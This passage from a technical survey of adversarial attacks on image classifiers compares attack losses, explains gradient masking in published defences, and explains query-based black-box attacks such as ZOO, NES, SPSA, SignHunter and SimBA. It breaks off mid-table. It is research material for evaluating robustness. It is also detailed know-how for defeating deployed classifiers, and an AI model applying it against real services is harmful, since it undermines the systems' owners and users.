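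Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that taking the sign of a gradient does not help once the gradient has reached zero. They studied targeted attacks, where the gradient vanishes at the end of the search instead of the start. While the model is confident in class y, the gradient of −log p_t for a target class t is close to the full ∇f_y − ∇f_t. It shrinks only once the model is confident in t, and by then the attack has succeeded. If t is the runner-up class, ∇f_y − ∇f_t is the gradient of the margin. An attacker can therefore keep cross-entropy and avoid the rounding problem by targeting the runner-up.

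### Large margins in ordinary and distilled networks

A model can have large margins without a deliberate defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no penalty on large weights and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The average margin was 7.2 for images on which FGSM succeeded and 18.7 for those on which it failed. A margin of 18.7 is just past the point where p_y rounds to 1, and the images on which FGSM failed had gradients about 60 times smaller than the others.

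Lee and Chandrakasan then made adversarial examples on a second network and tested them on the first. The second network had the same architecture and starting weights, but they trained it separately with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The first network's accuracy was 13.22% on the transferred examples and 14.04% under the direct attack. The difference is less than a percentage point, but an attack that never uses the target's weights should normally be clearly weaker, so even equal accuracy would suggest gradient masking.

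Aiming the direct attack at the runner-up class cut accuracy to 3.08%, and dividing the logits by 10 cut it to 3.51%. Both figures count an image as broken if either the original or the adjusted attack fooled the model. PGD had much less room for improvement, since it had already cut accuracy to 0.24% before any adjustment.

This kind of error can also distort comparisons between models. Under one l2 PGD attack, a network 16 times as wide as another looked 10.14 points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for vanishing losses and for the kinks in ReLU and max-pooling layers, the difference fell to 0.41 points.

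Defensive distillation produces large margins by design. Its softmax divides the logits by a temperature T before taking exponentials. The network trains at a high temperature but later runs at T = 1, so a scaled margin of 3 learned at T = 40 becomes a margin of 120. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, Liang and Samavi (2021) attribute the failure of early attacks to this change in temperature and note that the logits themselves do not depend on it. That is why Carlini and Wagner's logit-based objective succeeded. Liang and Samavi emphasise a factor of 1/T in the softmax derivative, but a constant factor can't change the sign of a gradient. The rounding of probabilities to 0 and 1 better explains why signed attacks failed.

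### Objectives that ignore the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed a loss that rescaling cannot affect. Sort the logits so that f₍₁₎ is the largest, f₍₂₎ the second largest and so on. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x) = −m(x) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎).

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a multiplies the numerator and the denominator by a, which cancels. In both cases the loss remains the same function of the input, so its gradient is the same too.

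In the three-class example from the previous section, the logits at (1, 0) are 3, 0 and −0.1, so the DLR loss is −3/3.1, or about −0.97. Multiplying the logits by 110/3 leaves the loss unchanged, at −110/113.7. The gradient is about (−0.66, 0.95) in both cases, so a signed step that increases the loss lowers x₁ and raises x₂. This is the step that succeeded when the attack used the margin, and that the attack missed when it used cross-entropy.

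The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and is positive only when the model misclassifies it. The denominator also steers the search towards changing the label by favouring points where the top two classes are close and the third is well behind. The loss needs at least three classes. The targeted version, which aims for a chosen wrong class, replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Otherwise, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target class ranked third.

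The plain margin depends on the scale of the logits, because its gradient grows with them. This growth doesn't affect steps that use only the gradient's sign, though Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause gradient masking.

On 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD, which sets its own step sizes, left 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53% with the same three losses. Changing the loss therefore strengthened the attack more than changing the optimiser did. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For l2 attacks, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

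Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept cross-entropy and worked out how far to rescale the logits. If the attack multiplies the logits by c, the part of the gradient that points towards the runner-up class has a factor of c(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling. They assume the rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so the relative error is smallest where this factor is largest. A large c pushes p₁ towards 1 and the factor towards zero, and a very small c shrinks the factor directly. With two classes, the best scaled margin is about 1.28 whatever the original margin, so at a margin of 110 the attack should divide the logits by about 86.

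Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best scale at every step. The table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks after 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The last column gives the published result for AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 iterations. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of two Auto-PGD attacks, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
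|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (Atzmon's network) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Atzmon's network is the outlier, with robust accuracy 39 points lower under T-MIFPE than under cross-entropy, but the plain margin did just as well as T-MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks in the l∞ tests, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did. It beat its predecessor MIFPE, which always scales the margin to 1, by less than 0.2 points.

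Yu and colleagues take the consistent gains as evidence that rounding is a core weakness of cross-entropy. But rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class in the gradient, so a gain of two points on a network with moderate margins may have nothing to do with rounding.

### A higher loss can be further from an error

Even without numerical error, cross-entropy can also mislead an attack, because it can be higher for an image the model classifies correctly than for one it misclassifies. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe such "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and illustrate them with two altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255. The attack fails on the first version, where the model gives the correct class a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, and the cross-entropy is 1.196. The attack succeeds on the second, where the correct class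 gets 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, but the cross-entropy is only 1.057.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the correct class. With ten classes, a model can be right with a probability barely above 10%, where the loss is almost log 10 ≈ 2.30. It can also be wrong with a probability barely below 50%, where the loss is just over log 2 ≈ 0.69. A loss between those values can therefore occur whether the model is right or wrong. With two classes, both limits equal log 2 and the ambiguity disappears.

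Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) instead tries to maximise P_τ − P_y, the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. It runs in stages, each starting from the previous stage's result:

1. The first stage lowers P_y. The gradient of −P_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by P_y, so the signed steps are the same as those of PGD on cross-entropy.
2. Stage n, from the second onwards, maximises a ratio that Liu and colleagues call the directional probability difference ratio. While the model is still right, the ratio equals (P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P_n), with a tiny constant added to the denominator. P_n is the nth largest probability.
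3. After the last stage, the attack starts a new cycle from the first.

In the second stage, P_n is P_τ, so only the constant remains in the denominator and the attack just increases P_τ − P_y. From the third stage on, the ratio resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits, and the attack also lowers P_n.

Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger and more computationally efficient than the previous best methods. But SDM does not solve the rounding problem, because every stage works on probabilities, whose gradients vanish at large margins just as the cross-entropy gradient does.

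### Fitting the objective to the way a model decides

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers on squared error instead of cross-entropy and concluded that this made them more robust. To keep the test fair, they switched the gradient attacks to squared error as well. At a perturbation budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, PGD left 4.1% accuracy on the cross-entropy network and 60.8% on the squared-error network, even though the attack on the second network used that network's own training loss.

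Other attacks on the same network suggest that PGD had stalled. BIM, with the same loss and budget but larger steps, reduced accuracy to 24.0%. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to 3.9% and DeepFool to 6.1%, but neither limits how much the input changes, so these two results don't show the accuracy at a budget of 0.1.

The gradient of squared error on softmax probabilities vanishes even faster than that of cross-entropy. With two classes, its derivative with respect to the margin m is −4p(1 − p)², where p is the correct class's probability. This shrinks like e^(−2m) as the margin grows, so it underflows at about half the margin at which cross-entropy's gradient does. The squared loss in the previous section had a different fault because it was applied to the margin itself. Some of the robustness may still be real. Saito and Roy found that the squared-error networks had Lipschitz bounds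 up to three times smaller, which means tighter limits on how fast each layer's output can change.

Saito and Roy also trained a network that assigns each class a random codeword of 128 numbers and chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to its output. The usual Carlini–Wagner objective treats each output as the score of a class, but this network's outputs are not class scores. Attacks using that objective produced the chosen wrong class for 36.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.6% of MNIST images. When Saito and Roy replaced it with a difference of distances to the codewords, success rose to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on MNIST. The new objective required the codewords and the nearest-codeword rule, which are part of the finished model, but not the training loss.

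Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found a similar mismatch in one of the thirteen published defences they broke in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The network computes a list of features and picks the class whose fixed centre is nearest. The original evaluation treated the negative distances to the centres as logits and ran PGD on cross-entropy. The largest of these logits was near 0 and the rest near −200, which suggests underflow.

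But dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then reduced the squared distance between the features and each wrong class's centre, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, so rounding had been only a small part of the problem. The successful objective closely resembles the defence's training loss aimed at a wrong class, but an attacker could have derived it from the classification rule alone.

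Label smoothing causes trouble at the opposite extreme, where margins are small. It lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% and shares the remainder among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using one-step FGSM examples that started from large random shifts. Without smoothing, PGD reduced accuracy to zero. When they spread 75% of the target over the nine wrong classes, accuracy under PGD rose to around 75%.

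A network that matches this target gives the correct class 25% and each other class 8.3%, a margin of only log 3 ≈ 1.1, so underflow can't explain the failure. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing flattens the loss near the training data, so the local gradient doesn't point in the directions where the model is weak. An attack using ordinary cross-entropy also pushes the input towards nine equally weighted wrong classes, and may not move it far enough towards any one of them. The exact training loss would be an even worse guide, because with smoothed labels its gradient is zero wherever the model matches the target, and an attack could then raise the loss by making the model more confident in the right answer.

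Smoothing alone was not enough, as the effect shrank considerably when Naseer and colleagues trained on ten-step attacks instead of one-step ones. They also attacked Feature Scattering, a published defence that uses strong smoothing. The table shows its accuracy under each component of AutoAttack. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
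|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 40.8% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 24.5% | 20.2% | 15.8% | 65.7% |

The choice of loss mattered most on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy divides its push among 99 wrong classes.

### A gap that came from the attack code

A large gap in attack success between two losses doesn't prove that the loss is at fault. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector of adversarial examples whose developers had tested it with their own version of PGD. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a margin loss. Success rates with these two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the code.

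The attack left out the sign operation, so it moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of by a fixed amount. For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient ranged from about 1 near the decision boundary to 10⁻⁵ or less where the model was confident, so the attack hardly moved from confident inputs. The size of the margin's gradient tended to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

The same effect occurs in the two-class model. If the attack doesn't take the sign of the gradient, a cross-entropy step is 0.047 times as long as a margin step at a margin of 3, and 0.000045 times as long at a margin of 10. If it does take the sign, the two steps are identical.

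The developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose. Even so, the 8.5% is weak evidence of how cross-entropy performs in standard PGD. The omission probably weakened the defence too. The detector measures an input's distance from the boundary by counting the gradient steps needed to cross it, and that count is unreliable when step length depends on the model's confidence.

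Another of the thirteen defences failed because of how its developers implemented the model. It combines several networks and passes their outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and cross-entropy then takes a second logarithm, which makes the calculation numerically unstable. The developers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into uniform grey.

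Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts for each, brought accuracy below 5%.

### A better objective or no gradient at all

Some people take failures like these as a reason to use gradient-free attacks. Others respond that the gradients were usable and the attacker only needed a better objective computed from the same outputs.

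Most of the cases above support the second view. On Atzmon's network, the zero-loss networks and the distilled ones, the logits had useful derivatives, and the problem arose in computing the loss from the logits. Using the margin, rescaling the logits or targeting the runner-up class avoided it. The codeword and class-centre networks needed an objective that matched their classification rule. The Feature Scattering results also support the second view. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than cross-entropy on two of the three datasets, but DLR and FAB beat it on all three. On SVHN, Square Attack overestimated the defence's robustness by far more than cross-entropy did.

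The first view is right when the model's gradients are useless. The clearest example among the thirteen defences is k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input affect which values are kept, so the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps. A gradient describes only the plateau where the attacker computes it, so it is a poor guide to larger changes, whichever loss the attacker uses.

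They therefore estimated an average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations per step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the standard network, where the developers had claimed 13.1%, and to 0.16% on an adversarially trained version, where the developers had claimed 50.0%. They kept cross-entropy as the objective and changed only how they obtained the slope. They say they estimated gradients from finite differences, meaning from changes in the output, but their printed formula averages exact gradients at the perturbed points.

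Two cases remain unclear. On the MMA network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.76%, more than seven points below the best single loss in Yu and colleagues' comparison. AutoAttack may have done better because it ran more iterations, targeted several classes or combined different kinds of attack. On the network that Naseer and colleagues trained with label smoothing, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 72.9% with cross-entropy and 64.6% with a margin loss, while their own attack reduced it to 29.7% in 50 steps. Their attack follows exact gradients, but its objective also includes the logits of a second model without masking, so it used more than the target's own outputs.

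A gradient-free attack still needs an objective. At a logit margin of 110, the computed cross-entropy is exactly zero at the input and at every nearby point, so an attack that only compares loss values can't tell which point is better. If the model returns logits, the attacker can use the margin instead. If it returns only probabilities that have rounded to 1 and 0, the attacker can't recover the margin and has to search further from the input until the scores change.

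## Estimating gradients from output scores

An attacker who has only a model's scores can't compute the gradient of an attack objective exactly, but can estimate it by changing the input slightly, querying the model and measuring how much the objective changes. The estimate can then replace the exact gradient in FGSM, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker doesn't need the weights or the training loss but does need many queries, and most research on these attacks has tried to reduce that number.

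### Turning probabilities back into a margin

Many services return probabilities instead of logits. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, show why this hardly matters. The logarithm of a softmax probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the constant cancels in a difference:

log p_y − max over k ≠ y of log p_k = m(x).

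An attacker who accepts any wrong class therefore needs only the two largest probabilities. If the two-input model returns probabilities, the three queries that recovered its weights from logits still work:

| Query | p₁ | log(p₁/p₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9526 | 3.0 |
| (1.1, 0) | 0.9644 | 3.3 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.9478 | 2.9 |

Dividing the changes in the last column by 0.1 gives (3, −1). The corresponding changes in raw probability are +0.0119 and −0.0047. Their sizes have a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 3 because the softmax curve flattens as the model becomes more confident.

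Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, use the Carlini–Wagner function with log-probabilities in place of logits. They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the logarithm makes the differences among the others visible. Other attacks use the plain difference between the two largest probabilities, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe as a widely used objective. With two classes, the slope of that difference shrinks roughly like e^(−m) as the logit margin m grows, which makes it hard to measure.

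### One input value at a time

ZOO is short for "zeroth-order optimization", which means optimization from function values alone. For an objective f, it estimates the derivative with respect to input value i by a central difference:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / (2h).

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in ZOO. Curvature causes an error proportional to h². The three-query example used one-sided differences, which need only d + 1 queries for a whole gradient but have an error proportional to h. Central differences need 2d queries, or 6,144 for a 32×32 colour image and 536,406 for a 299×299 one, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass.

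In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with two queries each, and updates only those values with Adam, instead of estimating the whole gradient at once. On CIFAR-10, its untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, fooled the model on every image, and its targeted attacks reached the chosen class 96.8% of the time. The average l2 change for untargeted attacks was 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the Carlini–Wagner attack with exact gradients. Bhagoji and colleagues give ZOO's query count as about 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 million per MNIST image.

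Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested whether estimated derivatives make an attack worse. They designed an attack on handwriting that limits the change to each pixel in proportion to its original value, so that an empty background stays empty. It repeatedly computes the Jacobian and solves a constrained least-squares problem. They ran this attack, and a version without the proportional limit, on two small MNIST networks. Each attack gave essentially the same results with the exact Jacobian as with one estimated by one-sided differences with h = 0.001.

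One advantage of finite differences here is that every query returns all ten outputs, so 785 queries give the complete Jacobian, whereas backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each class. An attack would need about 23,550 queries at the 30 iterations Beerens and Higham used in their other experiments. Their result is good evidence that the approximation does little harm when the model returns precise outputs, but larger images would still require more queries.

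### Random directions

An attacker can also change every input value at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimizing without derivatives. They draw n directions uᵢ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and compute

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

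Each term measures the slope along one direction and multiplies it by that direction. The estimate takes 2n queries, and the attacker chooses n. For small σ, its average over all possible directions is the true gradient. For larger σ, the average is the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the mean of f over random noise around x. Querying each direction both ways cancels f(x), which would stay in the sum as noise with only one query per direction.

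Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a close relative, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It draws directions v whose entries are +1 or −1 and estimates

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)] / (2δ) · vᵢ.

The original formula divides by each entry of v instead of multiplying, which gives the same result when the entries are ±1. Uesato and colleagues minimise the margin and move the input against ĝ.

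On the two-input model, the slope along the direction (1, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2. This gives the estimate (2, 2), whose second component has the wrong sign. The slope along (1, −1) is 4, which gives the estimate (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. If f is linear near x, each SPSA direction estimates every entry of the gradient as its true value plus the sum of all the other entries with random signs. Averaging over n independent directions gives an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖²/n for SPSA and (d + 1)‖g‖²/n for NES, where g is the true gradient. The error is therefore about √(d/n) times as long as the gradient, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

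For a 299×299 colour image and 50 directions, the error is about 73 times as long as the gradient. If all the gradient's entries have the same size, only about 50.5% of the estimated signs are right, and a signed step changes the objective by about 1.1% as much as a step with every sign right. But the estimate takes 100 queries instead of 536,406, or about 0.02% as many. As long as the steps are small compared with the perturbation budget, many rough steps make more progress per query than one accurate step.

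Ilyas and colleagues took PGD steps using the sign of the NES estimate. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations of at most 0.05, they made the classifier predict a randomly chosen class 99.2% of the time, using a median of 11,550 queries. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, so some images probably took far more than the median. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.6% and the mean was 4,910 queries.

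The attack also works when the model returns the score of only its top class. The attacker can't see how likely the target class is for the original image, so Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture of the target class instead. They alternate between raising the target class's probability and shrinking the allowed distance to the original image, while keeping the target class on top. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

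### Estimating fewer numbers

Neighbouring pixels often have similar effects, and an attack rarely needs every derivative. Bhagoji and colleagues divide the pixel values into random groups of eight, shift each group together, and assign the average slope to every value in the group. This reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a CIFAR-10 gradient from 6,144 to 768. They also measured slopes along only the 400 principal components of the data, the directions in which images vary most, but this requires images similar to the training set.

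The table gives untargeted results on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The first four rows use signed steps on the margin.

| Estimate | Steps | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 1 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| Random groups of 8 | 1 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Every value | 10 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Random groups of 8 | 10 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| SPSA | about 4,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping loses 19 points in a single step but only one point over ten steps, because the attack draws new groups at each step, which partly corrects the last one. SPSA did worse with the same number of queries. Its changes were also much smaller, averaging 44 in l2 length against 81 for the grouped attack (on a 0–255 pixel scale). Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA sensitive to its two step sizes, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

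ZOO reduces the dimension differently, by searching for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarging it to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 values to choose instead of 268,203. With at most 384,000 queries per image, the attack fooled an ImageNet network on 88.9% of images, although the average l2 change was about three times as large as with exact gradients.

A smaller search space may contain no adversarial example. ZOO found no 32×32 perturbation that made the model give one picture of a bagel any wrong label. Chen and colleagues then enlarged the perturbation in stages to 64×64 and 128×128, and the model labelled the picture a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

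### Estimating only the signs

FGSM and PGD with an l∞ budget discard the size of each derivative, so an attacker can skip measuring it. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, built an attack called SignHunter on this idea. Let s be a list of d signs. The slope of the objective along s is the total size of the derivatives whose signs s has right, minus the total size of those it has wrong. Each sign contributes separately, so the attacker can improve s one block at a time:

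1. Start with a list of signs s and query the model at x + εs.
2. Flip all the signs and query again. Keep the flip if the objective has improved.
3. Do the same for each half of the list, then each quarter, and so on down to single values.

For the two-input model at (1, 0), with ε = 0.8 and no limits on the input values, the signs (+, +) give a margin of 4.6. Flipping both gives 1.4, so the attacker keeps (−, −). Flipping the first sign raises the margin to 6.2, so the attacker undoes it. Flipping the second lowers it to −0.2, and the model misclassifies the input after four queries. FGSM finds the same adversarial example using the exact gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that about 2d queries are enough to do at least as well as FGSM, though their proof relies on the objective being close to linear within the budget.

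Most attacks finish much sooner because they don't need all the signs. In tests on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, getting the signs right for the 30% of values with the largest derivatives made them misclassify about 70% of images. With a limit of 10,000 queries, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries.

SignHunter compares objective values at the full distance ε rather than taking small steps to measure a slope, so it is close to a trial-and-error search.

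### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bandits, a successor to NES by some of the same people, starts from its previous gradient estimate because gradients change little between steps. ZO-signSGD takes the sign of a gradient estimate averaged over random directions. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds its attack on six query methods, including Bandits, ZO-signSGD, NES and SignHunter.

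The lowest query counts now come mostly from other kinds of attack. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists Square Attack, a random search, at 401 queries on average and 99.8% success. It reports that its own attack, which learns where to distort the image, needed fewer queries and fooled the model on every image within 3,500 queries. However, that attack made slightly larger l∞ changes than its competitors' budgets allow. The NES median of 11,550 queries is for a harder task, since NES had to make the model predict a chosen class.

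Estimating gradients can still produce smaller changes to the image. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack with GS-PowerHP, a newer method that works on a smoothed objective. Both fooled the model on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and GS-PowerHP made much smaller changes. On ImageNet, Square Attack again succeeded on every image, but GS-PowerHP did not. The size comparison is somewhat biased towards GS-PowerHP, because Square Attack has a different objective and stopping rule.

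### How few queries could be enough

*Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) proves that no method of estimating a gradient from T noisy function values in d dimensions can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than √(d/T). The error of estimates made from random directions depends on d and T in the same way, even without noise.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that in d dimensions, with two function values per step, the worst-case optimization error after a given number of steps is √d times larger than with full gradients. Reaching the same error therefore takes about d times as many steps. With a single noisy value per step, the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as d². These are worst-case results for convex functions, and attack objectives are rarely convex.

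The number of queries needed to find the gradient's signs also has a lower bound. If each query returned the number of wrong signs in a list of d guesses, there would be d + 1 possible answers, so each answer could carry at most log₂(d + 1) bits. Finding all d signs would then take at least d / log₂(d + 1) queries, which is 266 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 14,900 for a 299×299 one. Real scores don't include this count. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to estimate it from the scores, but the errors were too large for efficient search strategies to work. The NES median of 11,550 queries is below 14,900, which is possible because an attack can succeed with many signs wrong.

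In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as one who knows the model exactly. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training examples. Each query returns one of two labels, so q queries have at most 2^q possible sets of answers, and the attacker can choose among at most 2^q attack strategies. If each strategy works on only a small share s of the models that training could have produced, the attacker needs at least about log₂(1/s) queries.

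They apply this to two simple tasks:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. For data on two parallel line segments, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each part of the boundary depends only on nearby examples.
- For a small neural network that separates two concentric spheres, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number grows in proportion to d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

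A straight boundary between the two segments would be far easier to find, since two binary searches would locate it regardless of the training set's size. These bounds don't apply directly to attacks that use scores, because a score can contain much more than one bit. For example, d + 1 precise scores reveal the whole gradient of any linear model. None of these results gives a useful minimum number of queries for score-based attacks on ordinary image networks.

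### Where the measured slope misleads

If the two-input model rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the first three queries return 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95, and the estimated gradient is (2.3, 0) instead of (3, −1). A signed step of 0.8 lowers x₁ but leaves x₂ unchanged, so the margin falls only to 0.6 and the attack fails. Using finite-difference steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 returns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92, which give an estimated gradient of (3.3, −1.0) with both signs correct.

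Bhagoji and colleagues found that rounding the output scores to two decimals reduced the success rates of all their attacks to at most 28.0%. They left the attacks' settings unchanged, so larger steps might have restored some of that success. Random directions should also help, because changing all d input values by a small amount typically changes the objective about √d times as much as changing one value by that amount. For a 299×299 color image, √d is about 500.

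Larger steps also reduce the error from noise. If each objective value carries independent noise of standard deviation s, a central difference has a standard error of s/(√2·h). With s = 0.01 and ZOO's step of 0.0001, this is about 71, far larger than the true slope of 3. With h = 0.1, it is about 0.07. However, larger steps increase the error from curvature, so the attacker may have to average repeated queries instead. Averaging reduces random noise, but it doesn't help if the model is designed to return misleading scores.

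An attacker can still compute the margin from saturated probabilities if the service returns very small probabilities in full. Even after p_y has rounded to 1, the runner-up's probability stays accurate up to a margin of about 87, and the attacker can compute the margin from its logarithm. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem at the input on MNIST, where the Carlini–Wagner change of variables made the estimated gradients vanish for pixels close to pure black or white. Chen and colleagues clipped the pixel values instead.

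On a piecewise-constant model, such as a decision tree, most small steps leave the score unchanged and give a slope of zero. The few that cross a jump give a very large slope, which grows as the step size h shrinks. The attacker needs steps large enough to cross several jumps. Rounding the input has the same effect. If an attacker must send images with 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.0001 is rounded away before it reaches the model.

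Gradient masking can also affect estimated gradients, because with small estimation steps they approximate the same gradient that PGD uses. Bhagoji and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. One signed step succeeded 2.9% of the time with the exact gradient and 2.8% with the estimate. Repeated steps succeeded 78.5% and 76.5% of the time, respectively.

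Larger steps can get past some masking because they measure how the score changes over a distance instead of at a point. Uesato and colleagues make this argument for SPSA, one of the attacks they used to re-examine published defences. PixelDefend, which cleans an image before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy to below 10%, and a defence with non-differentiable operations fell from 15% to zero. An adversarially trained network stayed close to its original 47%.

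*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly reports that training methods that give some examples more weight tended not to improve robustness against SPSA, which the paper takes as a sign that these methods obscure gradients. But SPSA and NES still estimate only a smoothed local slope, so they will fail as PGD does if the objective is flat for as far as the attacker's steps reach, or slopes away from the nearest adversarial example.

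## Searching by trial with output scores

An attacker can use a model's scores without estimating a gradient from them. In random search, the attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the score moves in the desired direction. Each query only has to show which of two inputs has the lower objective value. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) traces the method back to Rastrigin in 1963.

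With two classes, the margin and the correct class's probability always rise and fall together, so a search guided by either one keeps the same changes. With more classes, they can move in opposite directions. In the three-class model from earlier, lowering x₂ by 0.03 at (1, 0) raises the margin from 3 to 3.03 but lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9134 to 0.9123. A search guided by the probability would keep this change, while one guided by the margin would discard it.

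### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built SimBA on this rule. It needs a fixed set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, and a step size a:

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Query the current input plus a·q. If the correct class's probability falls, keep the change.
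3. Otherwise, query the current input minus a·q, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, drop the direction.
5. Repeat until the model errs.

A targeted attack keeps the changes that raise the target class's probability instead.

On the two-class model, the directions can be the two input values. With a = 0.8, and x₂ picked first, the search goes as follows:

| Query | Margin | Probability of class 1 | Decision |
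|---|---|---|---|
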